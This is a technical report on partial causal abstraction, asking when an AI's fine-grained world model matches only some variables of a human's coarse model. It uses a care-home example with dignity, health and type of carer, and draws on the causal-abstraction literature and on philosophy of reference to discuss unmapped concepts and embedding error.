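# Partial causal abstraction: when an AI's model matches only some of a human's variables

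## Causal models and what it means for one to abstract another

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models of the same system, one detailed and one coarse. For example, a detailed model of a litre of gas could in principle track each of its roughly 10²² molecules, while a coarse model has only temperature and pressure as variables. The coarse model abstracts the detailed one when both predict the same effects for the manipulations that both can describe. In partial causal abstraction, only some of the coarse model's variables correspond to something in the detailed model.

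Partial abstraction matters for artificial intelligence because people state their wishes in coarse terms, such as health or dignity, while an AI system may predict the same events with a far finer model. The human model is the coarse causal model in which a person states concepts and values, and the AI model is the finer one that an AI uses to predict the same world. A counterpart of a human variable is a variable, or function of variables, that plays the same role in the AI model. If a human variable has no counterpart, a wish about it doesn't refer to anything definite in the AI model.

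### A causal model of a care home

A structural causal model consists of variables, one equation per variable, and a probability distribution over noise. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out.

Take a care home with three yes-or-no variables. A is who gives care: 0 for human carers, 1 for machines. D is whether a resident keeps their dignity, and H is whether the resident is in good health. Who gives care affects dignity and health, and dignity in turn affects health, so the arrows of the model run A→D, A→H and D→H. The probabilities are these:

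| Who gives care | P(D=1) | P(H=1) if D=0 | P(H=1) if D=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=0, human carers | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A=1, machines | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

We can write such a table as equations by adding random noise. Suppose U is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and D equals 1 when U is below 0.8 under human care or below 0.3 under machine care. A second, independent draw determines H in the same way.

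The person with this model values health and dignity equally, with utility 10H + 10D. Under human care, the chance of good health is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56, so expected utility is 5.6 + 8 = 13.6. Under machine care, the chance of good health is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69, so expected utility is 6.9 + 3 = 9.9. Machine care is better for health but much worse for dignity, so on balance this person prefers human carers.

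Setting a variable X to the value x is written do(X=x). This operation replaces the equation for X with X=x and leaves every other equation alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. If somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on either. The meat still cooks according to the flame, because the equation relating the two has not changed.

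Setting a variable is different from observing its value. The same entry describes Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency tends to make her eat bananas and tends to give her migraines, but the bananas themselves do not cause migraines. On days when she eats one, her chance of a migraine is about 0.65, because eating it is evidence of the deficiency. If she decides to eat one regardless of the usual causes, the chance is 0.26, the same as if she decided not to. Her intervention removes the arrow from the deficiency to the banana, so eating one is no longer evidence of the deficiency.

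The care home has the same feature in a milder form. Suppose, for this one calculation, that half of all homes use machines. Then 8 in 11 of the residents who keep their dignity have human carers. Health is worse under human carers at any given level of dignity, and the chance of good health among all residents who keep their dignity is about 0.68. Securing dignity for everyone by intervention, do(D=1), would make it 0.75. Dignity appears from observation to add about 13 percentage points to the chance of good health, but its real effect is 25. A person who wants to act on dignity needs the second figure, which only a causal model can provide.

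### Two routes to the same coarse state

Two causal models, one fine and one coarse, can describe the same system. A function τ (tau) maps each complete state of the fine model to a state of the coarse one. Even an arbitrary function can do this, so τ must also pass a test involving interventions to count as an abstraction.

The test can be illustrated with two heaters that warm two rooms. Heater 1 sends half its output to each room, while heater 2 sends a fifth to the first room and four fifths to the second. The coarse model has two variables, average output and average warmth, and its equation makes the second equal to the first. If heater 1 is set to 4 and heater 2 to 0, we can calculate the average warmth in two ways. We can intervene and then coarsen, using the fine model to find that each room gains 2 and then averaging the rooms to get 2. Or we can coarsen and then intervene, translating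 the setting into an average output of 2 and using the coarse equation to get an average warmth of 2. Both give the same answer. They also agree if heater 1 is set to 0 and heater 2 to 4, since the rooms then gain 0.8 and 3.2, which again average to 2.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, made this agreement into a definition. In their framework each model comes with a list of allowed interventions. Let P[i] be the probability distribution over fine states after a fine intervention i, and Q[j] the distribution over coarse states after a coarse intervention j. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one under τ if there is also a map ω (omega), from the fine list to the coarse list, such that

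τ(P[i]) = Q[ω(i)] for every allowed fine intervention i.

On the left, we intervene in the fine model and use τ to coarsen the result. On the right, we use ω to translate the intervention and then apply it to the coarse model. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) unify most of the definitions in the literature within one mathematical framework and call the general form of this equation "the fundamental rule of abstraction".

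The definition requires ω to be surjective and to preserve order. Surjective means that every intervention on the coarse list is the translation of at least one fine intervention. Otherwise, a coarse model could include "raise the temperature" even if no way of moving the molecules amounted to doing so. Preserving order means that if one fine intervention makes the same settings as another plus some extra ones, their translations must stand in the same relation. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without this second requirement. Two fine variables always cancel, so their sum is 0 without any intervention. A badly chosen ω can then translate "no intervention" as "set the sum to 0", and the equation above still holds.

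Whether a transformation is exact depends on which interventions are on the lists. Setting heater 1 while leaving heater 2 to its ordinary causes does not fix the average output, so this intervention has no translation and cannot be on the fine list. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their own examples of exact transformations would fail if they allowed more interventions. One of those examples generalizes the heaters. In a linear model, averaging the causes and averaging the effects gives an exact transformation if each fine cause contributes the same total to the fine effects and interventions set all the causes, or all the effects, together.

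Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example of failure. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested this by changing people's diets. Some trials found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects. Total cholesterol therefore violates what later work calls the abstract invariance condition, which requires fine states with the same coarse value to have the same coarse effects. The claim "total cholesterol causes heart disease" is not usefully true or false, because it doesn't specify which kind of cholesterol. Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that causal statements about coarse variables are meaningful only when an exact transformation relates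 the coarse model to a finer one. If they are right, this applies to "dignity improves health" as much as to "raising temperature increases pressure".

### Every coarse variable needs a counterpart

An exact transformation can hold between unrelated models. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which the only intervention allowed in either model is doing nothing, and the noise is chosen so that each model has one certain outcome. If τ maps every state of one model to the certain outcome of the other, the equation holds. This works in both directions, so each model counts as an abstraction of the other. This is possible because the noise, the allowed interventions and ω can be chosen separately. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the match to hold for every distribution over the fine model's noise, and they derive ω from τ so that it can't be chosen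 by hand to make the models match.

The strictest notion in their paper, and the one they expect to be most useful in practice, is constructive abstraction. The fine variables are divided into separate clusters, one for each coarse variable, with perhaps some left over, and each coarse variable must be a function of its own cluster alone. In their example, 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign that may run either of two advertisements. The coarse model replaces the voters with three groups of 33 whose members respond alike, and keeps only each group's number of yes votes and the winner. The votes of the first 33 people form the cluster for the first group's total, which is their sum. Fixing all 33 votes is an intervention on that total, but fixing only the third voter's vote is not an intervention on anything in the coarse model.

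The clusters show where in the fine model each coarse variable sits. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation between the models leaves this open. Someone who wants to find "health" inside an AI model is mostly looking for that location. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use the same construction to interpret neural networks. Their fine model is the network's own computation, whereas the AI model of the care home is a model of the outside world, but the formal relation is the same.

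All of these definitions let fine variables go unused but require every coarse variable to correspond to something in the fine model. Beckers and Halpern set the leftover fine variables aside, and Geiger and colleagues describe theirs as "forgotten". This is harmless, since the purpose of abstraction is to leave out detail. In a constructive abstraction, the cluster for each coarse variable must contain at least one fine variable. In an exact transformation, τ must give every coarse variable a value at every fine state, and surjectivity requires a fine version of every coarse intervention on the list.

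Beckers and Halpern considered a coarse variable that corresponds to nothing in the fine model. They start with any model and build a second by adding a switch, X*, that affects every other variable. When X* = 1, the second model behaves exactly like the original, and when X* = 0, it can behave in any way. The map τ copies the original state and adds X* = 1. If the noise never sets X* to 0, the second model counts as an exact transformation of the original, even though it describes possibilities that the original lacks. Beckers and Halpern considered this unacceptable in an abstraction, so they also required τ to be surjective, meaning that every coarse state is the image of some fine state. More recent definitions, including the one in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), keep this requirement.

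Even under the looser 2017 definition, τ cannot handle dignity the same way, by assigning D=1 to every state of the AI model. In the human model, the probability that D=1 is 0.8 after do(A=0) and 0.3 after do(A=1). An exact transformation has to reproduce both probabilities, so τ would need a function of the AI model's states that equals 1 with those frequencies and has the right joint distribution with health. Such a function would already be a candidate counterpart for D. If the AI model has no definite counterpart, the human model is not an exact transformation of it, and the definitions provide no way to describe the match on A and H, however close it is.

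Approximation does not obviously help. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) replaces exact agreement with a measure of how far apart the results of the two routes can be. This suits a map that is slightly wrong about everything, but the care home's map may be exactly right about two variables and omit the third. The standard definitions require surjectivity, though some recent work, including *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), relaxes it.

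Suppose the AI model of the care home contains thousands of variables, which record the person or device performing each task at each hour and every resident's pulse, weight, sleep and blood tests. A function of the task records corresponds to A, and a function of the medical readings corresponds to H, but D has no definite counterpart. A and H are therefore mapped variables, D is unmapped, and the map from the AI model to the human model is a partial map.

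A map that covers A and H but not D raises three questions. What kind of object is it, and what would make it correct? What does do(A=1) mean under the map, given that dignity is an input to the human's own equation for health? And what happens to the ten points of utility this person attaches to dignity when the AI model contains no definite quantity to base them on?

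## What it means for a human variable to have no definite counterpart

A map from the AI model to the human model could fail to supply a counterpart for dignity in at least four ways:

- Missed counterpart: the AI model contains a function that plays the role of dignity, but whoever made the map did not find it.
- Rival counterparts: several functions fit equally well in familiar conditions and disagree elsewhere.
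- Partial counterpart: something in the AI model corresponds to some values of the variable, or to some aspects of it, and nothing corresponds to the rest.
- Empty concept: the concept rests on a mistake, and nothing in the AI model corresponds to it.

The history of science offers good test cases for these distinctions, because scientists who replace a theory with a better one have to work out what the old terms referred to, if anything. The older theory corresponds to the human model in the care home example, and the newer theory corresponds to the AI model.

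### Telling the four apart

*How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) gives a method for finding what a theory's term refers to. We write down the theory's statements that use the term, replace the term with a blank, and look for whatever fills the blank and makes the statements true. For dignity, the statements might be that residents keep their dignity more often with human carers than with machines, and that keeping it improves their health with either. Lewis holds that if exactly one thing fits, the term refers to it, and otherwise the term refers to nothing, though he makes some allowance for things that fit a slightly corrected theory.

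The method requires us to know which statements are essential to the term, and usually nobody has decided this. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that the vagueness is often harmless. For example, it is unclear whether having a nucleus is part of what "atom" means, but the word applies to the same particles either way. Papineau also suggests asking people what they would say if a given statement turned out to be false. The statement is essential if they would say that no such things exist, but not if they would say that they had been wrong about those things.

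We can combine these ideas into a test for a human variable. We start with the statements the person treats as essential, then search the AI model for functions that satisfy them.

If exactly one function fits the list of essential statements, it is a missed counterpart. If several do, we can fully describe to the person a situation in which the functions give different values, and ask which value is right. If the person firmly chooses one, the list was incomplete and the counterpart was only missed. If the person knows every relevant fact and still has no reason to prefer one function, the functions are rivals.

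If no function satisfies the essential statements everywhere, one that satisfies them for some values or situations is a partial counterpart. If no function does even that, the concept is empty.

A weakness of the test is that a person faced with a strange situation may make up a new meaning on the spot instead of reporting the old one. Papineau answers that we would need extra evidence, such as an announcement, before concluding that somebody had changed a word's meaning. That seems reasonable for chemists, but perhaps less so for a person thinking about machine care for the first time.

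### Weight, mass and Field's argument

Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight. Suppose a 10-kilogram stone lies on the Moon, where it weighs about 16 newtons, and a 5-kilogram stone lies on Earth, where it weighs about 49. The stone on the Moon has more mass but weighs less. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, the philosopher Hartry Field concludes that there is no fact of the matter about which of two such objects was "heavier" in the sense the word had before Newton. People had used the word almost entirely for things on the Earth's surface, where objects with more mass also weigh more, so their usage does not favour either meaning. No third relation fits better. And if the word referred to nothing, nobody before Newton ever said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, which is hard to believe.

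Field had first made this kind of argument about Newton's own word "mass", in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Physicists can define two quantities in special relativity that both resemble Newtonian mass. Proper mass, or rest mass, is the same at every speed. Relativistic mass grows with speed: at 60% of the speed of light, it is 25% larger than proper mass. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, so Newton had no reason to separate them. Ryan (2002), in *Feyerabend and incommensurability*, sets out Field's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

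1. Newton held that momentum equals mass times velocity. This is true of relativistic mass and false of proper mass.
2. Newton also held that a body's mass does not change with its speed. This is true of proper mass and false of relativistic mass.
3. Each quantity therefore makes one of Newton's central claims true and the other false, and there is no basis for choosing between them.
4. Many of Newton's other statements about mass were true, so the word did refer to something. For example, a statement that an object on a pan balance has a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms can be true of both quantities.
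5. Newton's word therefore "partially denoted" each quantity and fully denoted neither.

Partial denotation differs from ambiguity. Each use of an ambiguous word has one of its meanings, but according to Field, every use of Newton's word partially denoted both quantities. A statement is true if it is true of both quantities, and has no definite truth value if it is true of only one. Neither of Newton's two central claims has a definite truth value alone, but together they are definitely false because no quantity satisfies both.

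The main reply denies the third premise. Ryan reports that John Earman and Arthur Fine argued in 1977 that Newton was referring to proper mass, and that modern physicists also mean only proper mass. On this account, Newton had a false belief about momentum at high speeds, but people can refer to things they have false beliefs about. Modern usage mostly supports Earman and Fine. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* quotes Einstein's advice not to speak of the mass of a moving body, because "no clear definition can be given" for it. *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) also holds that Newton's word referred to rest mass. It accepts that Newton was then also wrong about additivity, since the rest masses of a body's parts do not in general add up to the rest mass of the whole.

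Earman and Fine seem to be right about how physicists speak now. But to infer from this what Newton's word referred to, we have to assume that an old word refers to whichever candidate is favoured in the better theory. This may be fair to Newton, who was trying to describe whatever quantity actually appears in the laws of nature, but it would be a bad assumption about dignity. The most useful variable for prediction in the AI model might be staff hours per resident, and its usefulness is no reason to think that the person meant it. Even if Field was wrong about Newton, "heavier" still has rival counterparts, because physicists use both mass and weight.

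Ryan also describes Papineau's 1979 objection. Field believes that many of today's scientific terms are themselves indeterminate. Papineau argued that, if so, they can't show that any of Newton's statements were definitely true. Field could answer that some statements will remain true however physicists refine their terms. But the objection still affects what counts as a definite counterpart. A function that matches dignity perfectly in one AI model might split into two in a finer one, as Newtonian mass did, so a counterpart is definite only relative to a particular AI model.

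### Simultaneity and phlogiston

Some philosophers think that whenever a human variable has rival counterparts, one of them is the correct one and we have missed it. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field discusses an argument of this kind from Timothy Williamson. The argument is that Joe is either rich or not rich, and either way that is a fact, so there is a fact about whether Joe is rich even if nobody could ever discover it. By the same argument, one of the rival readings of "dignity" would be correct, but we would be unable to find out which.

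Field finds this "beyond belief" and replies that it confuses facts we can't check with questions that have no answer. Physicists need this distinction. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no experiment could show whether two distant events happened at the same absolute time, but Lorentz thought there was a fact about it and Einstein did not. A model built on Lorentz's theory would contain a variable for absolute time, whose value no measurement could reveal, but a model built on Einstein's theory would not.

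Absolute time order has a partial counterpart in Einstein's theory. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to travel from the Earth to the Moon. If a flash on the Moon comes 2 seconds after a flash on Earth, it comes later for every observer. If it comes half a second after, some fast-moving observers will find that it came first. "Earlier" and "later" therefore have absolute counterparts whenever light could have travelled from one event to the other, but "at the same time" has none for distant events. We could define a complete order of events by one observer's clocks, but that order would depend on the observer's motion, and it was essential to absolute time that it did not depend on anyone's motion.

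Phlogiston is the usual example of an empty concept. Burning things combine with oxygen from the air, but eighteenth-century chemists believed that they gave off a substance called phlogiston. Lewis and Papineau both conclude that the word referred to nothing.

Even phlogiston theory is not a clear case of terms that refer to nothing. Chemists called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with the phlogiston removed. Ryan describes Philip Kitcher's view that some uses of this phrase referred to oxygen and others to nothing, depending on the context. Someone who described breathing a sample of the gas was presumably talking about oxygen. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) goes further, arguing that phlogiston theory described some of the world's causal structure correctly and that some of its central terms can count as referring. For instance, the theory correctly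 treated burning and rusting as the same kind of process.

We could also find a counterpart for an empty concept by giving up more of what people believed about it, but the concept may then have many rival counterparts. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, discusses the ether, the medium that Maxwell thought carried light. If we drop the beliefs that the ether was mechanical and made of molecules, the word fits the electromagnetic field. But so little of the description is then left that it also fits quite different things, including collections of particles in empty space.

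### Four possible situations for dignity

Dignity could be in any of these positions, and different things would be true of the care home in each.

Suppose first that dignity (D) has a counterpart in the AI model that the search missed. Dignity might consist of many small things, such as whether staff knock before entering, how long residents wait for help, and who decides when they go to bed. The AI model has variables for all of these, but someone who checks them one at a time will not find a function that depends on hundreds of them. do(D=1) then already has a meaning in the AI model, and a better search would make D a mapped variable. To count as the counterpart, a function would have to match the human model's frequencies and also give the right answers in situations that the search did not use. The second test is needed because a flexible enough search can find a function that matches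 the frequencies for almost any variable.

Now suppose that the AI's model has two possible counterparts for dignity. One function represents whether residents control their own day, and the other represents whether other people pay them personal attention. Under human carers, both equal 1 for the same 80% of residents. Under machines, 80% control their own day but only 10% receive personal attention. With health as before, machine care is worth 6.9 + 8 = 14.9 if dignity means control and 6.9 + 1 = 7.9 if it means attention. Human care is worth 13.6 in both cases. The person's preference for human carers would then depend on a distinction they had never needed to make. Their own estimate, that 30% of residents keep their dignity under machines, matches neither the 80% nor the 10%.

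If dignity has only a partial counterpart, the AI model might contain a function for clear losses of dignity, such as when staff leave a resident in soiled sheets. Suppose 40% of residents suffer a clear loss under machine care and 10% under human care. These figures are definite and useful. But if nothing in the AI model divides the other residents into those who keep their dignity and those who don't, the share who keep it under machine care has no definite value, except that it is at most 60%.

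Finally, the concept might be empty. The person might believe that dignity is a quality one human being confers on another through care, and that this quality then sustains the body. But the AI model might predict health completely from conversation, sleep and waiting times, without any such quality. The arrow from D to H in the human model would then combine several separate causes, and do(D=1) would describe no change that anyone could make. The person might still want something that exists, just as a doctor who wanted dephlogisticated air for a patient would have been content with oxygen.

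Dignity most likely has rival or partial counterparts. People agree fairly well about clear violations and about ordinary good care, so the concept is probably not empty. But they formed it in a world where anyone who dressed or fed them was human, so it probably doesn't give a definite answer for every kind of machine care.

### What a probability of dignity would mean

If the counterpart exists but has been missed, a probability distribution over D makes sense. Each resident either keeps their dignity or does not, so someone who doesn't know which can assign 0.3 to one and 0.7 to the other and revise them as evidence comes in.

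With rival counterparts, we can list the readings and calculate the result for each. We could also average the results, but the answer would depend on the weights. Machine care is worth 11.4, less than human care, if control and attention have equal weight, but it is worth more than human care if control has a weight above about 0.81. A weight would normally express confidence that a reading is correct. Here neither reading is the correct one, and the person may already know everything relevant, so no evidence could support one weight over another. The weights could instead express how much the person cares about control and attention, but choosing them would then be a decision about values.

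Field proposes a different way to represent beliefs when a question may have no answer. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a resident has definitely kept her dignity, a 0.5 chance that she has definitely not kept it, and a 0.3 chance that the matter is indeterminate. On Field's proposal, this person should believe to degree 0.2 that she has kept it and to degree 0.5 that she has not. These degrees sum to 0.7, whereas the ordinary probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1. The missing 0.3 measures the person's confidence that there is no answer. The person should still be certain that she either has or has not kept it, since that is true on every reading.

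If the concept is empty, it is unclear what possibilities a distribution would cover. Setting D=0 for everyone doesn't solve this, because in the human model D=0 describes a resident who lacks something that would have improved their health. With D=0 for everyone under human care, that model predicts good health for 40% of residents, when the true figure is 56%. A mixture of residents with and without dignity recovers the true figure, but the AI model has no such groups. We can still be unsure whether the concept is empty, but this is ordinary uncertainty about whether the human model is right, not about the value of D.

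### Could the AI model the person instead?

A sufficiently rich AI model would include the person as well as the care home, and could predict when that person would use the word "dignity". This suggests an objection to the idea of unmapped variables. Let B equal 1 when the person believes that a resident has kept their dignity. B is a function of the AI model's variables and has a definite value in every state. If B counts as the counterpart of D, every human variable has a counterpart in a rich enough AI model.

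But B represents the person's belief about dignity, not dignity itself. According to the human model, securing dignity for everyone under human care would raise the share of residents in good health from 56% to 60%. If we instead set B=1 by showing the person misleading videos of happy residents, the share would stay at 56% unless this changed how the home was run. B therefore lacks the effect on health that dignity has in the human model. B also can't account for the person's mistakes about whether a resident has kept their dignity, because it is by definition whatever the person believes. Similarly, a perfect model of an eighteenth-century chemist would predict every use of the word "phlogiston" from the chemist's beliefs, even though phlogiston doesn't exist.

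A better version of the objection replaces what the person believes with what they would conclude if they knew every relevant fact and had time to reflect. Videos do not affect this idealized judgement, because changing it requires changing how the home treats its residents. Some philosophers would say that dignity just is whatever such a judgement picks out. The proposal also bears on what alignment researchers call the pointers problem, the problem of saying which things in the world a person's values refer to.

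This helps only if the idealized judgement is definite. If dignity has a missed counterpart, the informed person would give stable answers, and modelling that person would be an excellent way to find the function. If it has rival counterparts, the answers might depend on which facts the person heard first, or the person might say that both readings are acceptable. There would then be one function for each way of informing the person, and no reason to prefer any of them. If the concept is empty, the informed person might stop using the word, as chemists did with "phlogiston" once they understood combustion.

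## Defining a map that covers only part of the human's model

A map from the AI model to the human model can be partial in two ways. It can ignore some of the AI model's variables, such as the laundry schedule, or it can leave some of the human model's variables, such as dignity, with nothing mapped to them. Most definitions of abstraction allow the first but rule out the second by requiring the map to be surjective.

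### Ignored variables and unreached variables

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, give a small example in which a map ignores a fine variable. Their fine model contains environmental stress, smoking and lung cancer, and their coarse model contains only smoking and cancer. They relate the two using a definition that Eigil Rischel proposed in 2020, in which an abstraction consists of:

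- a set R of relevant variables in the fine model, here smoking and cancer;
- a map from R to the coarse variables, which must reach every coarse variable;
- for each coarse variable, a map from the values of its fine counterparts to its own values, which must reach every value.

Stress is not in R, so the map ignores it, just as Beckers and Halpern leave some fine variables outside every cluster. The coarse model still gives the right answers about smoking. In both models, the chance of cancer is 12% if we prevent people from smoking and 62% if we make them smoke (the figures are invented).

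Zennaro's review *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) gives an example of an unreached variable. The coarse model includes environmental factors that affect both smoking and cancer, but no fine variable maps to them. Zennaro notes that Rischel's definition rules this out, while the 2017 definition by Rubenstein and colleagues allows it. The fine model may treat an unreached variable as noise. For example, an AI might leave some of the variation in residents' health unexplained, and a person might attribute part of it to dignity.

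Zennaro also separates reaching every variable from reaching every value. This distinction matters if dignity has a partial counterpart, such as a function of the AI model that detects only clear losses of dignity. No fine state then corresponds to D=1, so D does not count as reached. The person could still add a variable for "clear loss of dignity" to the human model, and the map could reach that variable.

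### Causal embeddings

*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* slightly modifies Rischel's definition by adding a set S of relevant variables in the coarse model. The map from R has to reach only the variables in S, which makes the abstraction non-surjective. In this report's terms, the variables in S are mapped and the coarse model's other variables are unmapped.

On its own, this definition allows almost any map, including one that matches residents' pulse readings to "who gives care". A causal embedding is a non-surjective abstraction that also meets two conditions on the models' arrows.

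A mediated adjacency is a path of one or more arrows from one relevant variable to another that passes through no other relevant variable. The path condition requires the coarse model to contain a mediated adjacency from X to Y exactly when the fine model contains one from some counterpart of X to some counterpart of Y.

The common-cause condition concerns mediated confounders, which are variables outside the relevant set, or shared sources of noise, that have a path of this kind to each of two relevant variables. The coarse model must contain a mediated confounder of X and Y exactly when the fine model contains one for some of their counterparts. Checking both conditions amounts to removing the irrelevant variables from both graphs, which is called latent projection, and then checking that the arrows match.

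The paper's own example is an ecosystem. Its coarse model contains human hunters, predators, deer and squirrels. Nobody has a fine model of the whole system, but two groups of researchers have each modelled part of it:

| Coarse variable | Counterpart in the hunting model | Counterpart in the predator model |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | humans | none |
| Predators | none | wolves and eagles |
| Deer | deer | red deer and fallow deer |
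| Squirrels | squirrels | squirrels |
| (ignored) | berry bushes | – |

We can check the conditions with the equations the paper uses to simulate data. Wolves reduce both kinds of deer, eagles reduce fallow deer and squirrels, and fallow deer reduce squirrels. The coarse model therefore needs arrows from predators to deer, from predators to squirrels, and from deer to squirrels. The arrow from deer to squirrels is justified even though red deer have no effect on squirrels, because a single arrow in the fine model is enough to justify one in the coarse model.

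In the hunting model, berry bushes support both deer and squirrels. The map ignores the bushes, so they are a mediated confounder of the two animals, and the coarse model must also contain one. Predators fill that role, because they affect both animals and have no counterpart in the hunting model. The two confounders can be different things because the condition only requires each model to contain some common cause.

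### The care home as an embedding

In the care home, S contains health (H) and who gives care (A), but not dignity (D). Suppose the home plans every task a month in advance, and that R contains the task records and the medical readings at the end of the month.

The human model has two paths from A to H, the direct arrow and the path through dignity (D). Both are mediated adjacencies because D is not in S. The AI model matches them if at least one task record affects at least one medical reading, which is almost certainly true.

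Planning the tasks in advance matters. If a machine called a human nurse whenever a resident's pulse dropped, a medical reading would affect a task record. The human model would then need a path from H to A as well as one from A to H, and a causal model without cycles cannot have both. The map would fail on its two mapped variables for a reason unrelated to dignity. Zennaro points out that some useful abstractions deliberately drop weak causal links, but an embedding must keep every link between mapped variables, however weak.

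The common-cause condition also rules out a common cause of A and H in the AI model, because the human model has none. A home's budget could be such a cause, since a rich home might buy machines and better food. If the AI model includes the budget, we could repair the mismatch by adding it to the human model too.

The conditions constrain dignity itself less. They would still hold if care affected health only through dignity, if dignity affected health but did not depend on who gives care, or if dignity were an effect of health. They would fail if dignity were a common cause of A and H, unless the AI model had a common cause too.

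### The embedding error

The two conditions concern only arrows. To compare the models' predictions, *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* defines an embedding error. We choose some mapped variables to set and some to observe. We then calculate the result by the same two routes as for an exact transformation and measure the distance between the two distributions. The embedding error is the largest distance over all such choices:

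error = max over X′, Y′ in S of distance( Q(Y′ | do(X′ = τ(x))), τ[P(Y | do(X = x))] )

Here X and Y are the fine-grained variables that correspond to X′ and Y′, P is the fine-grained model's distribution, Q is the coarse model's, and τ maps fine-grained values to coarse ones.

The error for an ordinary abstraction has the same form, but it covers every coarse variable. In the care home it would have to include the intervention do(D=1), which has no counterpart in the AI model. The embedding error leaves out this intervention and compares the two models only on health under human care and under machine care. If the AI model predicts good health for 56% of residents under human care and 69% under machine care, as the human model does, the error is zero. If it instead predicts 75% under machine care, the largest gap is 6 percentage points.

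The definition leaves the choice of distance open. Zennaro and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance because it ensures that when we chain several abstractions, the total error is at most the sum of the separate errors. If we change the coarse model's cancer rates from 12% and 62% to 20% and 70%, the error by this measure is about 0.077.

The error is a maximum over the mapped variables, so removing a variable from S can never increase it. A researcher could therefore make a poor map look better by declaring the variables with the largest errors unmapped. For this reason, an embedding error is informative only together with the list of variables it covers.

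### Agreement in graph and agreement in numbers

An embedding matches the arrows, so the two models agree on whatever follows from the arrows alone. For example, the human model has no common cause of A and H, so comparing existing homes that have human carers with those that have machine carers gives the true effect of switching from one to the other. If the map is an embedding, the same comparison also gives the true effect in the AI model.

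Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, describe this property more generally. If we can calculate the effect of an intervention from observations using the coarse graph, we can also do so using the fine graph. They assume faithfulness, which means that variables connected in the graph depend on each other, with no effects that cancel exactly.

Matching arrows don't guarantee that the numbers match. For example, the arrow from A to H would be the same if the person believed that machine care made everyone healthy. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* proves the weaker claim that, if the graphs match, we can choose equations for the coarse model that make the embedding error zero.

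We may also have to change how the map combines values. The paper counts predators by adding wolves and eagles, and describes a consistent coarse model as "immediate" to define, but its simulation equations treat the two animals differently. With 15 humans and the berry supply at 1, 100 wolves and 10 eagles leave about 23 squirrels, while 90 wolves and 20 eagles leave none. Both cases have 110 predators, so this sum violates the abstract invariance condition, and no equation can give the exact number of squirrels from total predators. A coarse variable that recorded wolves and eagles separately would avoid the problem.

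The theorem implies little about unmapped variables, because it guarantees only that some coarse model fits, not necessarily the one the person has in mind. The proof constructs a coarse model in which any unmapped variable that influences a mapped one records all its inputs and passes them on. In the care home, D would become a record of who gives care, together with some noise, and H could depend on that record. This model would match the AI model perfectly on A and H, but D would have nothing to do with dignity.

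Two models can give matching results under every intervention and still have different graphs. In the paper's counterexample, X is 0, 2 or 4, Y is 0 or 1, and Z is their sum. The coarse model keeps X and Y but records only whether Z is odd. Since X is always even, it never affects whether Z is odd, so the coarse model needs no arrow from X to Z. The coarse and fine models match under every intervention. But the fine model has an arrow from X to Z, and the coarse graph wrongly implies that setting X leaves Z unchanged.

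The same thing could happen in a care home. Suppose machine care caused fewer heart problems but more infections, and the share of residents in good health stayed the same. A human model with no arrow from A to H would predict that share correctly, and the embedding error would be zero. The person might then wrongly conclude that the choice of carers has no effect on residents' bodies.

### Many human models fit the same partial map

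Even several embeddings with zero error may not determine a unique coarse model. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* shows this with two fine models, one covering X and Y and the other covering Y and Z. X equals 1 in 60% of cases. Y equals 1 in 30% of the cases where X is 0 and in 60% of those where X is 1. X therefore equals 1 in 75% of the cases where Y equals 1.

Suppose that Z equals 1 in half of the cases where Y equals 1. In those cases, Z might not depend on X. Or it might equal 1 in 60% of the cases where X is 1 and 20% of the cases where X is 0, since 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. Both possibilities agree with both fine models, because neither model contains both X and Z. The paper conjectures that the coarse model would be unique if at least one embedding constrained every arrow and every confounding link.

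In the care home, no embedding constrains the arrow from A to D or the one from D to H. The following human models all have zero embedding error if the AI model predicts good health for 56% of residents under human care and 69% under machine care:

| Human model | Dignity kept (human / machine care) | Good health under human care if we secure dignity for all | Expected utility (human / machine care) |
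|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% / 30% | 60% | 13.6 / 9.9 |
| Dignity does not affect health | 80% / 30% | 56% | 13.6 / 9.9 |
| Dignity does not affect health, and machines preserve it as well as humans do | 80% / 80% | 56% | 13.6 / 14.9 |

The original model and the last one lead to opposite choices of carer, so a perfect match on A and H gives no evidence of what the person believes about dignity, or of the preference that depends on those beliefs.

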